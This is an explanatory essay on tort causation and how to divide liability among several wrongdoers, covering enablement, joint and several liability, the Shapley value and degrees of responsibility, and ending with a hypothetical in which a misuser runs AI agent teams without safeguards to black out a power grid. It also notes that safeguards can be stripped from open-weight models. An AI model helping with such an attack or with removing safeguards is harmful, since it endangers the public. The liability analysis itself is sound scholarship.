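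Later in the century, judges recast the rule as a question about causation, asking whether the later wrong was a "superseding cause" that relieved the first wrongdoer of liability. They generally held that it was not if the first wrongdoer could have foreseen it, which largely destroyed the old rule. A person who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver is now liable to anyone the driver hits, and a school board that carelessly left a child behind after a fair was liable when somebody assaulted her. Abraham and White call this *enablement*.

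The Third Restatement treats such cases as ordinary negligence. Conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows somebody else's misconduct. If that misconduct is one of the risks that made the conduct careless, the first wrongdoer is liable, and the jury divides the responsibility. The tort scholars Goldberg and Zipursky, in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, object that this creates a general duty to avoid increasing the risk that other people will do wrong. They were writing about a 2005 draft, and they test it on some uncomfortable examples:

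- A person co-signs a car loan for a friend who is prone to road rage, and the friend runs somebody over.
- A woman meets a date at a bar that her violent ex-boyfriend sometimes visits, and he attacks the date.
- A fertiliser manufacturer knows that terrorists could turn its product into a bomb, does nothing about it, and terrorists do so.

As Goldberg and Zipursky read the draft, a jury could hold all three defendants liable. Yet judges had dismissed very similar claims. In 1999, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the owner of bombed buildings against a fertiliser manufacturer. Goldberg and Zipursky conclude that the draft changed the law rather than restating it.

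They also have a deeper objection. Suppose a badly made car stalls on a railway crossing, and the train driver, who has plenty of time to stop, deliberately runs it over. The Restatement would probably excuse the manufacturer because nobody could have foreseen this, just as it would if a sinkhole had swallowed the car. They think this reasoning ignores that the killing was the train driver's own act. In their view, a tort is a wrong done to the victim, which is narrower than antisocial conduct that ends in harm.

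The historical evidence does not refute Goldberg and Zipursky. Abraham and White show that liability for enabling a wrong is well established, but the defendants in these examples had dealings with the wrongdoer or the victim. One lent a car to a drunk, and another was a school with a child in its care. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that handing car keys to a drunk is careless, and that courts hold some remote wrongdoers liable on limited grounds. The dispute is about defendants like the fertiliser manufacturer, who had no dealings with the bomber or the victims. Foreseeability would do little to limit liability there, because after one bombing everyone can foresee another. The manufacturer's main protection would be a jury's view of which precautions were reasonable.

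The law also treats successive wrongs inconsistently. If the second careless person is the victim, who ignores a doctor's advice and gets worse, the doctrine of "avoidable consequences" bars any claim for the harm the victim could have avoided, so the victim bears that part of the loss alone. Abraham and White looked for a principle that would explain why courts treat some first wrongdoers so differently from others. They found no explanation persuasive, including a wish to find a defendant who can pay.

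The payment rules make this dispute more important. Suppose a jury assigns 5% of the responsibility for a bombing to the manufacturer and 95% to the bombers, who have no money. The manufacturer owes $5 of every $100 under several liability and all $100 under joint and several liability. Under section 14, it would owe the full $100 if a court found that it had failed to guard against the specific risk of a bombing. A judge who thinks $100 is too much may then decide that the manufacturer had no duty at all, and the victims would get nothing.

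### Losses that would have happened anyway

A defendant who was one of several sufficient causes can also argue that the damages should be smaller, since the victim would have suffered the loss anyway. The Third Restatement's volume on remedies deals with this argument in its own section 12, "Multiple Sufficient Causes". Sebok, speaking about the draft in March 2023, found four rules in it:

| | Second cause wrongful | Second cause innocent |
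|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous** | Both wrongdoers are open to liability for the loss, subject to the rules on shares | The Institute takes no position |
| **Sequential** | The first wrongdoer remains liable for the whole loss, and the second is not liable for it | The first wrongdoer is liable only for losses before the second event |

The merged campfires belong in the top left box. If lightning had started one of them, the case would move to the top right, where courts can either follow *Kingston* and excuse the person who set the other fire or follow *Kohn* and hold that person liable. The bottom row covers a second event that happens after the injury but before the trial and would have caused the same loss if the first had not.

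According to Sebok, the Institute took no position on the top right box because two principles conflict there. One is that each wrongdoer must repair the natural consequences of the wrong, which explains the top left box. The other is that nobody has to compensate a victim for harm that nature would have caused anyway, which explains the bottom right.

Sebok's first objection is to the bottom left box. Suppose a careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player with five years left on a contract that pays $1 million a year. A year later, on the day before the trial, a doctor's malpractice does damage that would also have ended the player's career. The cyclist owes $5 million. If a disease had done that damage instead, the cyclist would have owed only $1 million. Sebok does not see why malpractice should not reduce the cyclist's liability if disease does.

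In a post to a mailing list, Wright argues that a defendant has not made the victim worse off in the relevant sense if causes for which nobody is legally responsible would have produced the same injury, but that the defendant cannot use this excuse when the other causes were wrongful. In the player's case, if the cyclist had stayed at home, the player would have had a claim against the doctor for the last four years' pay. The cyclist's carelessness destroyed that claim, because the doctor can now reply that the career was already over. If the cyclist could also escape liability by blaming the doctor, the player would recover nothing for those four years, even though both had been careless. If the other cause had been a disease, the player would have had nobody to sue for those years, so the cyclist would not have destroyed any claim.

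Sebok's second and larger objection is to the bottom right box. Most of the decisions behind that rule involve a victim who died of an unrelated cause before the trial and so could not have earned anything afterwards. Sebok's harder example is a woman who becomes infertile through somebody's negligence and, the day before her trial, catches a disease that would have made her infertile anyway. Under the draft rule she is compensated for one year, although her disappointment will last for life. Sebok also sees a conflict with the draft's warning against cutting off damages because of "hypothetical events that did not occur". The disease did occur, but it did not make her infertile, because she already was.

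This objection has more force. If the woman's trial had taken place two days earlier, the jury would have compensated her for a lifetime, so the value of her claim depends on the trial date. Defenders of the rule can reply that juries must always guess about the future, and that the disease replaces a guess with a fact. That is reasonable for calculating lost wages, but less convincing for a loss like hers, which consists partly of having been wronged.

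Sebok's account describes a draft, and the wording may since have changed. The sentence about hypothetical events comes from a preliminary draft of 2022. The Council of the American Law Institute (ALI) approved a version of section 12 in January 2023, and the members approved the section at that year's annual meeting, according to the ALI's project page. The whole volume won final approval in May 2026. The ALI still had to prepare the official text then, but said that lawyers could cite the approved drafts in the meantime. For use in court, the approved draft is therefore a better source for the four rules than the talk.

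### Should a minor wrongdoer pay for everyone?

Wright (1988), in *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes*, defends joint and several liability on principle, arguing mainly that each defendant caused the whole injury. A jury that assigns 50% to each camper is comparing their conduct, not finding that each burned down half of the lodge. If A alone had been careless, A would have owed the owner $100, and it is strange for that debt to shrink because B was careless too. The but-for test had a similar fault, since a second camper's carelessness defeated the owner's whole claim, whereas under several liability it defeats half of the claim when B is bankrupt.

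The usual objection is that the rule makes a minor wrongdoer with money pay for everybody else. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* notes that people consider the pure form of the rule harsh for this reason. The best-known example is *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (Florida Supreme Court, 1987), in which a woman was hurt on a driving attraction when her fiancé's car rammed hers. The jury found the fiancé 85% at fault, the woman 14% and Disney 1%, but Disney had to pay 86% of her damages.

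Results like that helped business groups persuade legislatures. In 2011 the American Tort Reform Association, which represents more than 300 businesses, municipalities and professional firms, urged Pennsylvania to give up full joint liability, calling the state's system an "outlier". Its members have an interest in the question because they are the kind of defendants who pay when others cannot, but that does not make the objection wrong.

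Wright's argument partly answers this objection. If Disney's carelessness was a cause of the injury, Disney was paying for harm it had helped to cause. Tort law also doesn't normally keep damages in proportion to fault. A driver who looks away for a second and cripples somebody may owe millions. It is hard to see why a minor wrongdoer should owe less merely because somebody worse was also involved.

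The argument is weaker when the victim was also at fault. The woman in the Disney case was 14 times as responsible as Disney, yet all of the fiancé's share fell on Disney. Reallocation would have divided his 85% between them in the ratio of 14 to 1, so Disney would have paid about 7% of the damages and she would have borne about 93%. That seems fairer than the 86% Disney had to pay or the 1% it would have owed under several liability, since she and Disney both helped to cause the accident and neither could be sure of getting anything from the fiancé.

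The case for charging one person with the whole loss is also weaker when there are thousands of contributors. Each camper's fire would have destroyed the lodge by itself, so camper A plainly caused the whole loss. Paroline was a cause of Amy's whole loss only as one member of a very large group, and by her own lawyers' figures his part was one in 71,000. The NESS test counts both A and Paroline as causes, but the case for charging A with everything is much stronger.

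Wright starts from corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer owes the victim repair for the whole harm. Some supporters of proportionate shares reject this idea. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* concedes that showing a conflict with corrective justice is not enough if these supporters mean to base liability on a different ethical principle, but it questions whether they have found a convincing one.

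### How each rule affects care

Economists instead ask which rule leads people to take worthwhile precautions. Suppose two firms, A and B, can each spend $7 on safety. If both spend it, there is a 10% chance of an accident that causes a $100 loss. The chance rises to 20% if only one firm spends it and 30% if neither does. Each precaution therefore reduces the average loss by $10 and costs $7, so both are worth taking.

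Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing. If both firms have the money to pay damages, the choice between joint and several liability and several liability makes no difference. If B takes the precaution and A does not, A is the only careless party and must pay for any accident in full, at an average cost of $20. Taking the precaution costs A only $7, and B faces the same choice when A is careful.

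Now suppose B has no assets. It has nothing to lose, so it skips the precaution under either rule, and the chance of an accident is 30% if A skips it too. Suppose also that a jury would assign A 20% of the responsibility. Under several liability, carelessness would cost A an average of $6 (30% of $20), which is less than the $7 precaution, so A would skip it too. Under joint and several liability, carelessness would cost A an average of $30 (30% of the full $100), so A would buy the precaution even though B cannot pay.

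Under strict liability, where firms pay even if they were careful, splitting damages can discourage worthwhile precautions. Suppose A and B can both pay and always split the damages equally. A's precaution still prevents an average loss of $10, but $5 of that saving goes to B, so A will not spend $7 on it. Joint and several liability does not help, because contribution from B brings A's share back down to half.

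This fits a finding by the economists Bruno Deffains, Claude Fluet and Maïva Ropaul, summarised in *Introduction* (Wright, G'sell and Ferey 2016). They found that, with perfect information and full enforcement, a negligence rule produces the right amount of care, but a strict liability rule does not work if there is more than one potential defendant. They also found that when defendants' liability is limited, deterrence improves if courts stop requiring proof of causation, though it may still fall short of the ideal. A firm that can lose only what it owns has too little incentive to prevent large accidents, and making it pay more often partly compensates for that. But the firm would then have to pay for harm it did not cause, which Wright and Puppe regard as a sign that the economic theories are about something other than tort liability.

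Joint and several liability also has drawbacks. It doesn't make B more careful, and it can make A insolvent too. If A has $60, it can pay a $50 share but not the whole $100. If the bill would exceed $60 either way, A gains nothing by making an accident less severe, because it will still lose everything.

The rule also gives A a reason to check B's finances before working with B, and to insist that B buy insurance. This is useful when A has a few business partners whom it can check. A supplier with millions of anonymous customers cannot do the same, so it may have to raise prices for everyone or stop selling the product.

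## Methods for dividing one loss into shares

All the payment rules start from a percentage for each party. American juries usually set these percentages by *comparative fault*, which means comparing how badly each party behaved. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed ways to calculate shares from the causal facts instead.

### What a jury compares

According to Wright and colleagues, courts usually base shares on comparative fault, but may also consider how much each party contributed causally if they can measure it. The American Law Institute's volume on apportionment lists both factors. In judging a party's conduct, jurors should consider:

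- how unreasonable it was in the circumstances, and how far it fell below the legal standard;
- the party's abilities and disabilities;
- whether the party knew about the risk, was indifferent to it, or intended the harm.

They should also weigh the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. That strength depends on how remote the connection was, when each party acted, and how the harm compares with the risks the conduct created.

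Suppose camper A ignored a ranger's warning about the wind, while camper B poured water on the fire but missed a few embers. A jury might assign 75% of the responsibility to A and 25% to B. If both can pay, A ends up paying $75 of the lodge's $100 value. Another jury could choose 60% and 40% on the same evidence, because the list includes factors to consider but no method for turning them into percentages.

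French law uses a similar pair of factors. In a preface to *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez 2016), the economist Bruno Deffains explains that people liable for a loss share it according to the gravity of their fault and the causal role of their actions. If nobody was at fault, only causal role counts, and if causal role can't determine the shares, they pay equally.

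### Whether causation has degrees

Both systems assume that one cause can play a larger role than another, but Wright denies that causation comes in degrees. In his view, conduct either passes the NESS test or fails it, so each camper caused the loss of the whole lodge. The Institute's volume likewise avoids the phrase "shares of causation" because it wrongly suggests that an indivisible injury can be divided by causation. Its "strength of the causal connection" mostly concerns remoteness and foreseeable risk, which bear more on the scope of liability than on how much of the harm someone caused.

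The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that defendants should pay for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it. Both he and Wright start from corrective justice, but Wright uses it to defend making each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss.

Kaiserman agrees that an event either is a cause or is not. If several people surround a tree, it makes no sense to say that one of them surrounded it more than another, but one may have contributed more to surrounding it by covering a wider gap. In Kaiserman's main example, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash. Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and the background conditions, and 0.2 given the rainstorm and the same conditions. The drunkenness then contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, and the rainstorm about 18%. (The original article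 printed the two results the wrong way round, and *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) corrected them.)

In the case of the two mills, one released 2N units of waste and the other released N, and 2N was enough to ruin the stream. Wright holds that each mill caused all of the damage. A jury could still divide liability two to one, because it can measure the waste, but it would be comparing amounts of waste rather than degrees of causation. Kaiserman's method assigns 100% of the contribution to the large mill and none to the small one, because the large mill's waste was certain to ruin the stream and the small mill's waste had no chance of doing so alone.

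That result is hard to defend, since the small mill's owner escapes liability only because the neighbour polluted more. If the large mill had released slightly less than 2N, the small mill's waste would have been necessary for the damage. Dividing by quantity avoids this problem, but it works only when the contributions have a common unit, and rust and excess load on a chain have none.

Hart and Honoré noticed that people talk about degrees of causation when they say an event was "partly" or "mostly" due to something. They suggested that if courts wanted a causal basis for shares, the most rational one would be how dangerous each person's act was. The French lawyer Boris Starck thought no conceivable criterion could measure the influence of several causes. Ferey and Dehez quote both views in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016) and offer a criterion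 that needs no common unit. Their criterion builds on work by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who measured degrees of causation with the indices that political scientists use for voting power.

### Averaging over every order

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the *Shapley value* in 1953 as a way for people who act together to divide a joint gain or cost. Applied to a tort, it has four steps:

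1. For every possible group of wrongdoers, work out the loss that the group would have caused if nobody else had acted wrongfully.
2. List every order in which the wrongdoers could have joined in.
3. In each order, charge each wrongdoer with the loss added by joining.
4. Average each wrongdoer's charges over all the orders.

In one of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms pour chemicals into a pond where the victim raises salmon. Firm 1 pours in 50 units and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. The salmon die once the total passes 75. The but-for test picks out only firm 1, because the other two would have poured in just 60 units between them. But firm 1 could not have killed the salmon alone either. There are six possible orders:

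| Order of joining | Running total | Firm that takes it past 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 50, **80**, 110 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 50, **80**, 110 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 30, **80**, 110 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30, 60, **110** | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30, **80**, 110 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 60, **110** | 1 |

Firm 1 makes the difference in four of the six orders, so it pays two-thirds of the loss. Firms 2 and 3 pay one-sixth each. The orders are only a way to calculate the shares, since the firms may all have polluted the pond on the same day.

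With many wrongdoers, it is quicker to group the orders together. If *n* is the number of wrongdoers, *s* is the number in a group *S*, and *v(S)* is the loss that *S* would have caused, then the share of wrongdoer *i* is the sum, over every group *S* that includes *i*, of:

[(*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v(S)* − *v(S* without *i)*]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the other members of *S* come before *i*. The second is what *i* adds to the group.

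Ferey and Dehez see the Shapley value as a natural partner for the NESS test. The but-for test measures only what a wrongdoer adds when joining last, after everyone else. The Shapley value also counts what the wrongdoer adds to smaller groups. If no wrongdoer reduces the harm by joining, anyone with a share above zero must turn at least one insufficient group into a sufficient one, which is close to what the NESS test requires. For the merged campfires, whichever fire joins first destroys the lodge and the second adds nothing. Each camper is first in one of the two orders, so each pays half.

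The calculation cannot replace the NESS test. If B's fire arrives an hour late, the first step still gives the same figures as for merged fires, so under the calculation B again owes half the value of the lodge. A court therefore has to remove preempted causes before it calculates shares.

The answer also depends on who counts as a separate wrongdoer. In the two-mill case, the large mill adds the whole loss whether it joins first or second, so the small mill pays nothing. If two firms had each released half of the large mill's waste, each of the three would pay a third. The small mill's share therefore depends on how its neighbours are organised. On Puppe's view, its status as a cause depended on this too. A court could avoid this by treating each N units as a separate contribution, which gives the large mill two-thirds and the small mill one-third, but it would then be dividing by quantity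 again.

### Why choose this average

A court might just as well divide every loss equally, or use some other formula. The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that always meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole loss.
- Someone who adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- Two people who add the same amount to every group pay the same.
- If a case combines two separate losses, each person's share of the total equals the sum of that person's shares of each loss.

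The first three are easy to accept in a tort case. The last, *additivity*, means that the shares do not depend on whether a court hears two claims together or separately. Suppose polluters A and B destroy a fish farm worth $60, and polluters B and C destroy another worth $40, with both polluters necessary each time. Taken separately, A and B owe $30 each for the first farm, and B and C owe $20 each for the second. A single calculation for the whole $100 gives the same totals of $30 for A, $50 for B and $20 for C.

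The third condition rests on an unstated judgement that wrongdoers are equal whenever their causal roles are equal. This makes the division simple when there are many similar contributors. Each of the 26 mill owners would pay one twenty-sixth, however many of them it took to ruin the creek. If all the offenders in Paroline's case counted equally, he would owe the $47 that Roberts mentioned.

Ferey and Dehez also propose two limits on what any wrongdoer should pay. The share should be at least the damage that person would have caused alone, and at most the extra damage they caused by joining in. The Shapley value stays within these limits in most cases. But each of the merged campfires would have caused $100 of damage alone, and neither added to the damage from the other, so the limits require each camper to pay at least $100 and at most nothing. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that no division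 can satisfy both limits here, and that the Shapley value still assigns each camper half the loss. The best reason for equal shares in this case, where the but-for test fails, is therefore that the two campers' positions are identical. The upper limit cannot support any division of this loss, because it is another form of the but-for test.

### When one injury makes another possible

The two limits work better when injuries happen in sequence. Suppose three people injure a victim one after another, and no later injury could have happened without the earlier ones. If the injuries cost *d₁*, *d₂* and *d₃*, the Shapley value gives these shares:

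- The first wrongdoer pays *d₁* + *d₂*/2 + *d₃*/3.
- The second pays *d₂*/2 + *d₃*/3.
- The third pays *d₃*/3.

One method divides each loss equally among everyone whose conduct was necessary for it, so nobody pays for an injury that happened before they became involved. Ferey and Dehez prove that this is the only rule under which a person's share never depends on earlier damage, the shares add up to the total, and someone who causes no immediate damage pays the same as the next person in the sequence.

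In *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English appeal from 2001, the court had to divide a loss between two defendants. A bank employee who had had polio as a child tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt and injured her weak leg. Hospital doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated, and she agreed. The court valued the loss from the fall at £53,945 and the loss from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to pay for all of the first loss because the doctors had not contributed to it. The bank and the doctors had both contributed to the amputation, and the court assigned 25% of that loss to the bank and 75% to the hospital trust.

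| | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Shapley shares | £109,949 | £56,004 |
| The court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 |

Equal shares would not reflect the court's view that the doctors were much more responsible for the amputation. Ferey and Dehez therefore use a weighted Shapley value. They assign each wrongdoer a weight for fault and divide each loss among those who caused it in proportion to their weights. In *Webb* the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The result matches the method in the Institute's apportionment volume, under which juries separate the damage into parts by causation and then divide each part by responsibility.

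Ferey and Dehez conclude that courts already use the logic of the weighted Shapley value. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because some pair of weights would also have matched a 90 to 10 or 50 to 50 split of liability for the amputation in *Webb*. Any division fits when all the wrongdoers were necessary for a single indivisible injury. The theory does usefully rule out charging the hospital for the fall, but the weights come from the court's judgement about fault, and the formula provides no way to check them.

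### How close a party came to being decisive

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004. A party's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the result depend on that party's conduct. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so its degree is 1, and anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

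Halpern illustrates degrees of responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining supporter became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. This matches the common feeling that a voter in a landslide is less responsible for the result than one in a close contest.

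The next table compares it with the Shapley value. Every party's conduct is all or nothing, and the last two rows use Ferey and Dehez's examples of the salmon pond and the railway bridge. In the bridge case, three people put weights on the bridge, which collapses under a train. The first weight was enough to bring the bridge down, and so were the other two together.

| Structure | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
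|---|---|---|
| Either of two causes is enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both of two causes are needed | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Any two of three are enough | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Pond: firm 1 plus either of the others | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Bridge: the first weight, or the other two together | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 each |

In the first row, a single change, putting out the other fire, is enough to make a camper decisive. In the second row, both causes are needed, but the Shapley value does not distinguish the two cases. It also gives two-thirds each to Firm 1 in the pond case, which was necessary but not sufficient, and the first weight on the bridge, which was sufficient but not necessary. The degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases, but it gives the heaviest weight on the bridge the same score as each of the lighter ones.

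The two measures differ because they have different purposes. Shapley shares always add up to the whole loss, so a court can use them directly to set what each party pays. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to the whole loss. They total 2 when two causes are both needed, and 6 in the 6–5 election. If equal discharges from 15 of the 26 mill owners were enough to ruin the creek, each owner has a degree of 1/12, because 11 of the others would have to stop before that owner became decisive. The owners' degrees then total 26/12, more than twice the loss.

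A court could scale the degrees down until they add up to 1. The firms at the pond would then pay a half, a quarter and a quarter. But scaling removes what made the measure distinctive, because parties who are all alike would get equal shares whether they won narrowly or by a landslide. The degree of responsibility seems more useful for deciding whether a contribution was too small to justify any liability, though even there it would favour people who join a large crowd of wrongdoers.

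The answer also depends on which values the causal model allows, as in Halpern's example of the two effluent discharges. The small mill's degree of responsibility is 0 if the large mill could only have released 2N or nothing, but 1/2 if the large mill could have released N instead.

### What the causal measures leave out

Neither measure takes account of fault, so both can treat people identically when most jurors would not. If an arsonist's fire merges with one that a camper carelessly left burning, both measures treat the two people the same. They also treat a driver who raced through a red light the same as one who forgot to signal, if both failures were needed for the crash.

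Chockler and Halpern address part of this problem with a second measure, the *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected, given what the person knew. Halpern uses the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but no marksman knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman who has it bears a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others bear 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

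Halpern points out that what a person *should* have known may matter more in law than what they did know, and the measure can use that instead. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible in the causal sense but free from blame if nobody could have known about the side effect. This version of the measure is close to the idea of negligence, but it does not cover malice or how easily someone could have avoided the danger. The weighted Shapley value can cover these only because a judge includes them when setting the weights.

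### When nobody knows how the causes combined

Both measures also require the court to know what each group of causes would have done. It often does not. If a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos gets lung cancer, no test can show what would have happened with only one of the exposures. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, calculate shares from the disease rates in four groups of people. A Norwegian study had found these rates of lung cancer:

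| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Did not smoke | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smoked | 0.95% | 4.51% |

The worker must belong to one of five *causal types*, which describe when that person would get cancer. Luo and colleagues divide responsibility separately for each type:

| Type | The worker gets cancer | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | Only with both exposures | 50% | 50% |
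| Parallel | With either exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Smoking-only | Whenever the worker smokes | 100% | 0% |
| Asbestos-only | Whenever there is asbestos | 0% | 100% |
| Doomed | In any case | 0% | 0% |

They then average these shares, weighting each type by its probability given that the worker had both exposures and developed the disease. This assumes that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and that active causes share responsibility equally, as in the table. It also assumes no confounding, meaning that after adjusting for measured differences, people in the four groups do not differ in other ways that affect their risk.

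Let *r₁₁* be the rate with both exposures, *r₁₀* the rate with smoking alone, *r₀₁* the rate with asbestos alone and *r₀₀* the rate with neither. The shares are:

- Smoking: (*r₁₁* + *r₁₀* − *r₀₁* − *r₀₀*) ÷ 2*r₁₁* = 51.77%
- Asbestos: (*r₁₁* + *r₀₁* − *r₁₀* − *r₀₀*) ÷ 2*r₁₁* = 45.57%
- Neither exposure: *r₀₀* ÷ *r₁₁* = 2.66%

Luo and colleagues do not mention the Shapley value, but their formula gives exactly the same result. Treat the disease rate as the loss and let the two exposures join in each order:

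| Order | Added by smoking | Added by asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83 | 4.51 − 0.95 = 3.56 |
| Asbestos first | 4.51 − 0.67 = 3.84 | 0.67 − 0.12 = 0.55 |
| Average | 2.335 | 2.055 |

Dividing the averages by 4.51 gives 51.77% and 45.57%. Smoking's average is [(*r₁₀* − *r₀₀*) + (*r₁₁* − *r₀₁*)]/2, which is half the numerator of Luo and colleagues' formula. The results match because their 50–50 and 100–0 shares are the Shapley values for each type, and the Shapley value is additive, so averaging over the types gives the same answer as one calculation with the average rates.

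Smoking's Shapley share stays the same even though the rates do not determine how common each type is. Among workers like this one, the parallel type could account for anywhere from 0% to 12.20% of the cancers, and the synergistic type for 66.74% to 78.94%. If the parallel type is one percentage point more common, the synergistic type must be too, and the smoking-only and asbestos-only types must each be one point less common. Smoking then gains half a point from each of the first two types and loses one point from the smoking-only type, so its share does not change. The Shapley value does not distinguish "both needed" from "either enough", which is an advantage here because the data cannot fully distinguish them either. The average degree of responsibility for smoking, by contrast, could be anywhere from about 85% to 91%.

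The formula also divides the loss into shares, which the but-for test does not do. On the same figures and assumptions, there is an 85% chance that the worker would have avoided cancer without smoking, and a 79% chance without asbestos. Each exposure was therefore probably a but-for cause, but the two figures add up to 164%, so they cannot serve as shares.

A share based on an average can be wrong in an individual case. If the worker belonged to the smoking-only type, an employer that paid 45.57% would be paying for a cancer that the asbestos did not cause, while for a worker of the asbestos-only type it would be paying less than half of what it should. As with market-share liability, the errors balance out only over many cases.

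The equal split is also a choice, and Luo and colleagues show how the shares change if a court chooses differently. One alternative treats negligent exposure at work as more blameworthy than smoking, so it assigns asbestos 60% in synergistic cases, 70% in parallel cases and even 20% when smoking alone was responsible. Asbestos's overall share then rises to between 56.19% and 57.41%. This is a range because the unknown mix of types no longer cancels out. A second alternative gives more weight to the worker's own vulnerability and assigns 32.55% to smoking, 30.07% to asbestos and 37.38% to background factors. The disease rates are the same each time, so whether the employer owes 30% or 57% depends entirely on the court's choice of rule.

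## Which parties would count as causes of an AI catastrophe

Most tort claims to reach American courts over general-purpose AI models concern chatbots. One family, for example, is suing OpenAI over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been using ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence claims in such suits will depend on causation. These suits usually involve one company and one victim, but an attack on infrastructure could involve several companies, each of which could blame the others.

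### An invented attack on a power grid

In a hypothetical case, a misuser who wants to black out a region hires two teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. One team runs on a model from developer A and the other on a model from developer B. The misuser reaches both through a platform whose owner, deployer C, checks neither its customers nor what they do with the agents. Neither model has a safeguard against attacks on infrastructure, although a careful developer would have installed one. The two teams attack the power grid at the same moment and disable it. Either team alone would have disabled it just as quickly.

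Assume also that an ordinary check would have led C to close the misuser's account before the attack. Each safeguard would have stopped the team running on that developer's model, but not the other team. The blackout therefore needed the misuser, C, and either A or B:

Blackout = Misuser **and** C **and** (A **or** B)

Each name stands for one piece of wrongful conduct: the misuser's attack, C's failure to check, and the missing safeguard in each developer's model. The table shows what happens if a court corrects one and leaves the rest unchanged.

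| Correction | Result | But-for cause? | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misuser does not attack | The grid keeps running | Yes | Yes |
| C checks its customers | The grid keeps running | Yes | Yes |
| A installs the safeguard | B's team disables the grid | No | Yes |
| B installs the safeguard | A's team disables the grid | No | Yes |

Under the but-for test alone, the victims could sue C and the misuser, who probably has no money. The two companies that built the models would both escape liability, each because the other had also been careless.

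Under the NESS test, the misuser, A, B and C are all causes. One sufficient set contains the misuser's attack, C's failure to check, A's missing safeguard, and background conditions such as a grid that agents can reach over the internet. Without A's missing safeguard, the rest of that set is not enough to produce a blackout, so A is a cause. A second set, with B's missing safeguard in place of A's, makes B a cause. The misuser's attack and C's failure belong to both sets, like the dry weather in the lodge case, so they also pass the but-for test.

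An American court could reach the same result without mentioning the NESS test. Under section 27 of the Third Restatement, A and B are both factual causes, because the carelessness of either would have been a but-for cause if the other had been careful. The result would be less certain if three developers each had a team and disabling the grid took any two of the teams. No developer's carelessness would then be enough on its own, so the victims would have to rely on comment f and its causal sets, which some courts have not fully accepted.

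### The missing safeguard, not the model

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the plaintiff in a negligence claim must link the injury to the aspect of the defendant's conduct that made it unreasonably risky, which scholars call *tortious-aspect causation*. If a driver was speeding, for example, the court compares the journey with a slower journey, not with staying at home. The existence of A's model was not wrongful, so the court can't find that A caused the blackout just by making it. The court has to imagine the same model with the safeguard installed and ask what A's team would have done.

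That is easy in the invented case, because the facts include the answer, but it would often be hard in a real one. If A's mistake was to skip a safety test, the victims would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that A would then have fixed the model or withheld it. Ramakrishnan reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks AI models are too opaque for victims to prove this reliably. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable, so that victims would only have to connect the model to the harm.

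Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962) went further. A sailor fell overboard and was discovered missing more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain did not try to rescue him. The court ordered full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have found him alive.

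These decisions would help the victims of the blackout prove that a safeguard would have stopped A's team. They would not help with B's team, because nobody doubts what it would have done, so the victims would still need section 27 or the NESS test.

The wrongful aspect also depends on how A released the model. Suppose A had published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anybody could run a private copy. Ramakrishnan notes that malicious users can easily remove the safeguards from such a copy, and that research on sturdier safeguards has not yet succeeded. If the misuser would have removed the missing safeguard anyway, its absence made no difference, and the victims would have to argue that A was careless to publish the weights at all.

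*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal who uses the model to write a destructive computer worm. The criminal would have failed without access to the model, or if it had had reasonably effective safeguards. The criminal's need for access links the company's carelessness to the harm only if a careful company would have withheld the model, while the missing safeguards do so if a careful company would have released it with better protection.

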